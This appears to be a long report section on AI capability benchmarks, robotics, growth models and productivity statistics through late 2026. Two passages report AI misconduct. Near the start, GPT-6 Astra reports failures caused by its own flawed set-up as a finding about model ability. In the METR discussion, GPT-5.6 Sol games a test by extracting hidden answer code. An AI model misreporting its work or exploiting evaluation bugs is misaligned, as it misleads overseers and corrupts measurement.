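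In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful employee would have suspected the set-up.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something different: how long a task can be before models start to fail at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, which are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model on each task six times. It then fits a curve, which one can write as

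chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon and the 99 percent horizon is one ninety-ninth of it. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would then be 80 percent reliable on 10-hour tasks but 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 24 minutes. The value of β is only illustrative, and METR does not report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

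Failures are also less random than the curve suggests. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks it reliably completed could assign it those and get much better than 50 percent reliability.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. If a working week is 40 hours, the task length has grown about seventeenfold since GPT-5, though METR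 changed its set of tasks in between.

Long time horizons are hard to measure. In January 2026 only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and in May METR still warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also makes results harder to interpret. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model had exploited bugs in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

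The November update added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Tests built from paid work

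Most of METR's tasks come from computing, so they measure little of what accountants or architects do. OpenAI built GDPval to cover more of the economy. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the largest American industries. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compare a model's work with another expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, the best model won or tied in 48 percent of comparisons. By December, a newer model, GPT-5.2, had reached 71 percent.

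The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, produced very different results that same autumn. *AI Still Can't Do Most Real Jobs* (2026) explains that the index uses whole projects of the kind clients post on freelance sites, and counts a project as done only if a client would accept the result. The best AI agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, completed 2.5 percent of the 240 projects. About 46 percent of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and 36 percent involved incomplete work.

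AI can tie with experts half the time on GDPval and fail at 97 percent of freelance projects without either result being wrong, because the tasks differ. GDPval gives the model a clear brief with the necessary files and asks for one product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. The freelance projects took people nearly 30 hours on average, many involved animation, 3D models or architectural drawings, and one bad file could make a whole project fail.

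Other tests fall between the two. *APEX-Agents* (2026) gave eight models 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that would each take an experienced professional one to two hours. The best model completed 24 percent on the first attempt. In mid-2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested models on professional work from many industries. The College Fix reported that the models scored below 25 percent overall and 2.6 percent on the hardest tasks. Both results predate the current models.

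The choice of tasks can matter as much as the grading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that tests should concentrate on fields where advanced AI will be most valuable, and they criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. Their test has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to compare the best models, but GDPval's method is better for step 1, which is about "many activities".

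### Mathematics beyond any person's reach

AI has surpassed the best mathematicians, at least at solving problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. No single mathematician could match that score, because the problems come from too many branches of the subject. GPT-6 Astra has also helped to solve problems that had been open for years.

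Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one scale, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6 Astra also settled long-open problems in mathematics but missed a badly designed experiment that a person capable of solving those problems would probably have noticed. Exceptional ability in one field is therefore weak evidence of ordinary competence in another in an AI model.

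### Whether test scores overstate usefulness at work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have relied on tests that bear little relation to real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own researchers assign. Naam used this data to estimate the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, then compared it with the length implied by their test scores. For the same models, the test-based length was 33 times the length based on OpenAI's data and 41 times the length based on Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the test-based estimate was 26.7 hours, while the company data put the figure at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

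METR would accept part of this criticism. Its tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and it compares models with people new to the project. An experienced employee who already knows the code would finish much sooner. METR has also found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly criticizes the tasks for being too far from real work.

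The size of Naam's gap is less certain than its existence. The test-based figures are estimates that Naam converted from Epoch's index. Naam also lists impossible requests among the criticisms of the article. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If 15 percent of requests are like that, a model must succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With β at 1 in METR's formula, this cuts the measured 80 percent horizon to a quarter of its true length, and a 19 percent share of impossible requests cuts it to a twentieth. Nobody outside these companies knows the real share, but a modest one could account for much of the gap.

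OpenAI's own figures show that AI agents often need human help with research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI followed this in November with a report on where agents succeed and fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks related to running models. These results come from AI researchers using their own company's best tools, so most workplaces probably get worse results.

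The main reply is that performance on real work is also improving quickly. In February 2026 Epoch AI tried to automate three tasks from one researcher's job, and the models failed at all three. By October the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements in the larger set of tasks, and in November the best met 82 percent. The sets may not be fully comparable, but a rise of that size in a month is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's success rates also rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer through its screen, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes per task and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes.

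Better models also help people more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR gave participants eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The trial was small and covered only one task, but a person was in charge throughout, as in most workplaces.

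Progress on tests can also take a while to show up at work, because someone still has to find the errors in a report that meets 82 percent of the requirements and send it back for correction. Once the score reaches the required level, the employer can stop checking and saves much more. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

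However, Naam found that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. HRD America's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported in June that scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen more slowly than scores on tests of separate skills. People also get better at a job by doing it, but the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models improved when Epoch had them play a complex board game repeatedly. Working for long periods is less of a problem. The June issue mentions a programming task on which an AI worked for 19 days without human help.

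For mental work, step 1 is already true of many separate tasks, especially those with clear instructions and a result that someone can check. It is not yet true of most jobs. Whether it becomes true of them depends mainly on AI's judgement and ability to learn, where there is the least evidence of progress.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is the physical job in which machines have come closest to replacing people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 2,500 driverless taxis in late 2025. By early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week in six American metropolitan areas, or more than 20 trips per car per day. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reached 250,000 fully driverless trips a week in October 2025, and a smaller rival, Pony.ai, had more than a thousand vehicles by the end of that year. Another Chinese company, WeRide, began commercial driverless trips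 in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. These services are still small, since New Yorkers take more taxi and ride-hailing trips in a day than Waymo was then providing in a week.

Over 127 million miles up to September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is the company's own analysis, though it uses crash reports that American law requires. The cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so only one or two deaths would be expected over that distance even with average human drivers.

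Waymo's cars steer themselves, but they can request advice from remote staff in unclear situations. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Human drivers would have managed without them, but so many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at once that they stopped and blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. The cars also operate only in areas Waymo has mapped and tested, whereas a licensed driver can drive in an unfamiliar town.

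### Robots and drones

Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. China installed 295,000, more than all other countries together, while Japan installed about 44,500 and the United States 34,200. About 4.7 million were in use worldwide. Most of these machines repeat a programmed movement, such as a weld, far more quickly and precisely than a person. They match people at one task because engineers have arranged the factory around that task.

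Warehouses are less predictable. Amazon said in 2025 that it had a million robots, compared with about 1.5 million employees. Many of the robots carry shelves to workers, who pick out the goods. The hard part is handling objects of every shape. That year Amazon introduced a robot with a sense of touch that could handle about three-quarters of the types of item the company stocks.

Humanoid robots, which have arms and legs, are meant to work in places built for people. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025, most of them from China. That is very small compared with the number of industrial robots, and many went to laboratories and exhibitions. The American company Figure reported that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over eleven months. This was useful work, but a single repeated task of the kind that ordinary industrial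 robots already do. 1X, which began taking orders for a household robot in 2025, planned to have employees steer it remotely through chores it had not learned.

Navigation is simpler for civilian drones because there are few obstacles in the air. Zipline has delivered blood by drone to hospitals in Rwanda since 2016 and has made more than two million deliveries across several countries. Farmers use drones even more widely. The Chinese manufacturer DJI estimated that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use at the end of 2024, mainly for spraying crops.

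| Machine | What it does by itself | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Drives passengers within a mapped area | Advise it in odd situations; clean, charge and repair it |
| Industrial robot | Repeats a set movement | Program it, lay out the factory, clear faults |
| Warehouse robot | Moves shelves and sorts parcels | Pick awkward items, load lorries |
| Humanoid robot | A few practised tasks | Most of the work in a factory or home |
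| Delivery or farm drone | Flies a planned route and drops or sprays its load | Load it, change batteries, supervise flights |

### Why physical work has moved more slowly

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to get computers to do well on adult reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. That is still broadly true, largely because of the available training data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written. No comparable record exists of what people's hands feel and do when they fold a shirt, so robotics companies have to collect that data, often by having people steer robots.

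Models then improve by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A model can attempt thousands of proofs at the same time, but a robot has to attempt each task in real time and may break something. Simulations help, although they reproduce friction and soft materials poorly.

Mistakes in the physical world are also harder to correct than mistakes in text. Nobody can undo a collision, so a driverless car must be very reliable before it can be used at all. Automated driving advanced sooner than automated housework partly because a car has few controls, roads have rules, and companies could record millions of miles of ordinary driving. Robots also spread more slowly than software because somebody has to build and maintain each one, while a developer can offer a better model to every customer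 within hours.

### How much of the world's work is mental

The gap between mental and physical work matters more in some countries than in others. In the United States, about four in ten employees work in mainly manual occupations, such as cooking, cleaning, building, driving and care. This suggests that roughly 60 percent of American working hours are mental and 40 percent physical, though most jobs mix the two. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2025 that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of American working hours, with software accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. This estimate covers what is technically possible for individual tasks, so it is not a forecast of job losses.

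Worldwide, the proportions are closer to the reverse. Farming and industry employ about half of all workers, and if four in ten of the rest do mainly manual work, the physical share would be about 70 percent. Some people in industry work at desks, so two-thirds is a reasonable guess. AI that matched people at all mental work but no physical work would therefore cover well over half of working hours in the United States but only about a third worldwide, and less in countries where most people farm.

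## Whether machines that match people would speed up growth that much

Machines that match people would not necessarily speed up growth that much. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s and is far better than people at arithmetic, yet American growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes this comparison from the economist Charles Jones. People who expect AI to be different think it could replace labour in general, whereas earlier machines replaced it only in particular tasks.

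### Why the supply of workers limits growth

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

output = A × labour^0.7 × capital^0.3

where A is total factor productivity. The exponents add up to 1, so a country that doubles both its workers and its machines doubles its output. If it doubles only the machines, output rises by 23 percent, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. A bakery with ten bakers gets a lot out of a second oven and very little out of a twentieth.

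A country can build machines faster by saving more, but saving doesn't give it more workers. The other source of growth is productivity (A), which rises through research and better organisation, and research is also limited by the supply of workers.

For most of history this limit was looser. More food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food, so growth sped up over the centuries. This loop broke around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that AI could restore it, because extra income would again pay for extra workers, this time machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews this argument and similar ones.

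### Growth when machines are the workers

Suppose machines could do every job. The economy would then grow as fast as its stock of machines:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of output that goes into new machines. Depreciation is the share of existing machines that wears out each year. With a saving rate of 0.3, output of 0.5 a year per unit of capital and depreciation of 0.05, growth is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.10, or 10 percent a year. Output would double about every seven years.

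The same formula gives the growth of capital today. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use figures for the United States that amount to a saving rate of 20 percent, output of 0.4 per unit of capital and depreciation of 5 percent, so capital grows by 3 percent a year. If Americans saved 30 percent instead, capital would at first grow by 7 percent a year. But there would be no extra people to run the extra machines, so each machine would produce less. Growth would be back at 3 percent once output per unit of capital had fallen to about 0.27. When machines also do the workers' jobs, output per unit of capital need not fall, and fast growth can last.

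Explosive growth of 30 percent a year is much harder to reach. With the same saving and depreciation, a machine that cost $1 million would have to produce about $1.17 million of output a year, since (0.30 + 0.05) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.17. That isn't absurd, because much of today's capital is houses and roads, which cost a lot and pay off slowly. But AI chips go out of date quickly, and if depreciation were 20 percent, the machine would have to produce about $1.67 million a year.

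Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap a "digital worker" would have to be, meaning an AI system that does as much as an average American employee. In their model, growth passes 30 percent if

cost of one digital worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

They started from a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and put the cost of equivalent hardware at about $15,000. At that price a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, and many countries save that much. At $50,000 the required rate is about 46 percent, far more than Western countries save.

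This result requires only more machines, not new inventions. But it assumes that a rack of chips can do the average job, and perhaps two-thirds of the world's work is physical. Robot bodies would add to the cost and take time to build.

### The feedback through research

Machines that could do research would raise A as well. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu express the idea in two equations:

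output = A × capital^β

growth of A = constant × A^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here β measures how much output rises when the stock of machines grows. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates, and λ how much extra spending speeds up the search. Growth keeps accelerating if

λ ÷ φ + β > 1

The best available estimate of λ ÷ φ for the American economy is about 0.32, so doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25). If doubling the machines also doubles output (β = 1), doubling both machines and research multiplies output by about 2.5. That pays for more than twice as many machines and experiments in the next round, so each round of growth is faster than the last.

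The condition would still just hold if land and minerals ran short and β fell to 0.7. At 0.6 it would fail. Doubling everything would then multiply output by only 1.89, so growth would slow over time.

Taken literally, the accelerating version reaches infinite output on a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen, because some limit missing from the equations, such as the supply of energy, would constrain growth first.

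Davidson gave a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if people develop sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth would happen by 2100. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land or energy, and found none decisive. They thought regulation could prevent the acceleration, but that this would probably require a lasting agreement among governments that all had reasons to break it.

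They also warned against confidence in their own estimate, because it applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. For example, economists measured the 0.32 from research done by people.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a model of how compute improves AI with models of automation and economic growth. It includes the cost of expanding investment quickly, which the simple formulas ignore. Users can change the assumptions in an online version and see how projected growth changes, but the results still depend on how easily machines can replace people.

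### Bottleneck tasks

In the models above, machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, study what happens while some tasks, which they call weak links, still need people. Jones's favourite illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though the rest of the shuttle worked.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks must come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so output stays limited even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

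The arithmetic is simplest at σ = 0.5, where

output = 1 ÷ (sum of each task's share ÷ amount of that task)

Suppose the economy starts with one unit of every task, so output is 1. Machines then make half the tasks free. The amounts of those tasks become unlimited, and their terms in the sum fall to zero. If the remaining tasks keep the same workers and equipment, output is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If machines make nine tenths of the tasks free, output is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. More generally,

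new output ÷ old output = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is the share of total costs that the free tasks used to account for.

How many times output grows when machines make some tasks free:

| Tasks that become free, by share of cost | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (about the share of software in US output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33 percent (a rough figure for mental work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
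| 50 percent | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. At that value, free and unlimited mental work would raise American output by less than 20 percent. But the result is very sensitive to σ, and nobody has observed an economy in which a third of all work suddenly became free.

The table also leaves out the work displaced workers could do in the remaining tasks. If half the tasks were free, and the people who used to do them moved to the other half and worked equally well there, those tasks would have twice as many workers. At σ = 0.5, output would then be 4 times its old level instead of 2. With nine tenths of tasks free, it would be 100 times instead of 10. But retraining on that scale would take years, and some workers would be poorly suited to the new work, such as programmers retraining as nurses.

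Either way, this is a one-time rise in output. Growth afterwards depends on how quickly people get better at the remaining tasks or machines take them over. Growth during the rise depends on how long automation takes. A tenfold rise over ten years means growth of 26 percent a year, while the same rise over forty years means 6 percent.

Jones and Tonetti then studied automation's past effect on growth and found that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving tasks from people to machines that were improving faster.

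Jones and Tonetti measured how much of each industry machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT to list the industry's tasks and estimate when each was automated. They call the measurement "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They also simulated the future, with research feedback included, in two versions. In one, machines throughout the economy improve at their historical pace. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

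Growth would have to reach about 3 percent to match the 1.1 percentage points that the industrial revolution added. In the slow version, growth stays below that rate for the next half-century, while in the fast version it is far above it within a few years. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect something in between.

Even the slow version is close to a threshold. Its long-run growth rate is

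Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti get Φ = 0.95, which with population growth of 1 percent implies that growth will eventually reach 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9 percent. At 1 or above, growth explodes. No one can measure Φ precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

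In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement over growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, because it assumes automation will arrive sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow for. In the version of their paper that it discusses, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040.

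People also find ways around bottlenecks. Email removed the need for most letters without making postal workers faster. A fixed list of tasks misses changes like this. But choosing what to work on has proved hard to hand over to machines. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. GPT-6 Astra's flawed pilot experiment points to a similar weakness.

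Step 2 depends on how complete the automation is. If machines could do nearly all work, including physical work and research, most growth models imply a change larger than the industrial revolution. If they could do only mental work, a large but temporary boost is more likely. With σ between 0.3 and 0.5, automating mental work would raise output by 19 to 50 percent. Spread over twenty years, that would add roughly 1 to 2 percentage points to annual growth, and then the boost would end. A longer boost would have to come from faster research.

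### Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made one of the lowest forecasts in 2024 in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It uses a result called Hulten's theorem, which for small changes says

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu put the share at 4.6 percent and the saving at about 14 percent. Multiplying them gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.06 percent a year. He got each figure by multiplying two others.

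| Factor | Acemoglu's value | Does 2026 evidence change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | About 20 percent | Yes. The estimate reflected the language models of 2023, and models can now do far more |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | About 23 percent | Probably. The figure came from a study of computer vision, and AI has become much cheaper |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | About 27 percent | Yes, for some tasks. It came from trials of early chatbots that helped people, while agents now finish some tasks alone |
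| Labour's share of costs | A little over half | No |

The cost of AI has changed fastest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. Many tasks that were too expensive to automate in 2024 are therefore worth automating now.

Suppose instead that AI could affect 44 percent of work, McKinsey's estimate for software, that half of this work is worth automating, and that automating it halves the labour cost. The gain is then 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.53, or 5.8 percent over ten years. That is almost nine times Acemoglu's figure, but only about 0.6 points a year, roughly half of what the industrial revolution added. The two 0.5s are guesses, chosen to show what it takes to get a larger answer.

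Other economists reached similar numbers with the same method. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula and got about 0.7 points a year. Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from data on how customers use its Claude models, according to adhikars11 (2026) in *AI Economics*.

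In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu still estimated the gains from AI at about 0.55 percent over ten years. His 2024 paper argued for a figure this low because the early trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, and gains on harder tasks would be smaller.

The formula suits modest changes over a few years. It leaves out new products and any speedup in research, and it breaks down when machines take over a large part of the economy. Acemoglu's result is therefore a forecast that the next decade will be ordinary, and it is of little use for predicting what would happen if step 1 came fully true.

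### AI as a normal technology

Some sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly but still expect slow economic change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they allow for very large effects, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the development of AI methods, the development of products and adoption as separate steps. A better model can appear within months. Turning it into a product that a hospital can rely on takes longer, and then the hospital has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for errors and rearrange its work. The pace of these last changes depends on how fast people and institutions can adapt, however capable the model is. Regulators and managers slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a finding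 that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

There are several replies. People can use AI on computers and phones they already own, while electricity needed power stations and wires. New companies can build their work around AI from the start and take business from those that don't reorganise. AI can also do some of the work of adoption. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, in which 32 percent said their organisations had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. And the more a system works like a competent employee, the less an employer has to reorganise to use it.

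So far the evidence mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that use of AI is widespread but shallow. Carollo and colleagues likewise report that most firms use it lightly or not at all. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce in the coming year, but only about half that share reported a decline a year later.

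But large organisations are adopting AI faster. In the same survey, the share of them using AI agents beyond the trial stage rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while the share of smaller organisations doing so stayed at 22 percent.

The argument is also stronger against explosive growth than against step 2, because change that took forty years could still match the industrial revolution, which took longer.

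### What the statistics show by late 2026

American output per hour outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The Bureau's November release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, had put the increase at 2.1 percent. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity is therefore growing faster than in the 2010s, but at about its normal post-war rate.

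Economists disagree about whether AI caused the improvement in productivity. In February, Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the annual average of the previous decade. His argument, reported in Fortune (2026), relied partly on a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If the economy grew well with so few extra workers, each worker must have produced more. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas had seen no effect in the national figures but changed position in March after similar revisions.

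Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve disagree. They think AI's effect on national productivity is still small, because most of the improvement in productivity began before businesses used generative AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reported that a Goldman Sachs analysis found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two uses. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, did find that AI raised productivity at the industry level, but the result depended on assumptions about timing.

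The timing supports Carollo and colleagues. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, cannot have started an acceleration that began in 2019 or 2020, though AI may have helped to sustain it.

Spending on AI is much easier to see than gains from using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. This spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. It was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Rising share prices also encourage people to spend more, and including this brings the effect to about 0.6 percent.

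These figures describe demand, and Furman deliberately left out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman writes that the signs of such gains are "debatable and not large". Furman also acknowledges in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve model behind the estimate tends to show small responses.

Investors are betting on much more. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects spending of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of American GDP a year. That would be a larger share than the country spent on canals, railways or electrification during their booms. A 10 percent return on the total would be about $1 trillion a year. This shows how much some people expect AI to earn, but many railway investors also had high expectations and were ruined.

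Few companies so far report that AI has added much to their profits. In the McKinsey survey, 80 percent of people who use AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37 percent of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025. Only about 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of profit to it and called its effect significant. These answers are all respondents' own impressions, and Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains are smaller than those executives perceive. Bottlenecks could explain part of the gap between reported productivity and profit, since an analyst who finishes a report in half the time may still wait a week for approval.

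Surveys in other countries have found similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent of firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

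The recent strength in productivity has also not extended to the euro area, where output per hour rose by only about 1 percent in total between late 2019 and mid-2024, compared with nearly 7 percent in the United States, according to the European Central Bank. Much of that gap opened before generative AI could have contributed to it.

### The delays with electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw little benefit until the 1920s. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, put up lighter single-storey buildings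 and stop one machine without stopping them all.

Rinehart (2026) described this history to a US Senate committee, drawing on the economic historian Paul David. By David's account, factory electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–17. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners of working steam-driven plants had little reason to scrap them, and much of the switch to electricity therefore had to wait for new factories.

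Computers followed a similar course. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but American productivity grew by only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". After 1995, growth doubled to about 3 percent a year for roughly a decade as businesses reorganised around computers and the internet, then fell back.

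The way statisticians count investment adds to the delay. Suppose a company pays fifty employees to spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI. The statistics include their hours but count almost none of the new procedures as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the procedures begin to raise output, and measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and New York Fed (2026) uses it to illustrate the transition to AI. Brynjolfsson thinks American companies are now passing from the investment phase to what he calls the "harvest" phase.

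Anyone can explain away a disappointing figure by saying the gains will come later, so that argument needs limits. Even real gains can be small by the standard of step 2. The computer boom added about 1.5 percentage points to growth, more than the industrial revolution did, but for only ten years. Baily, Byrne and colleagues find that generative AI resembles both general-purpose technologies and inventions that improve research itself, such as the microscope. They still expect the gains to depend on how quickly businesses adopt it, a process that has historically taken a long time.

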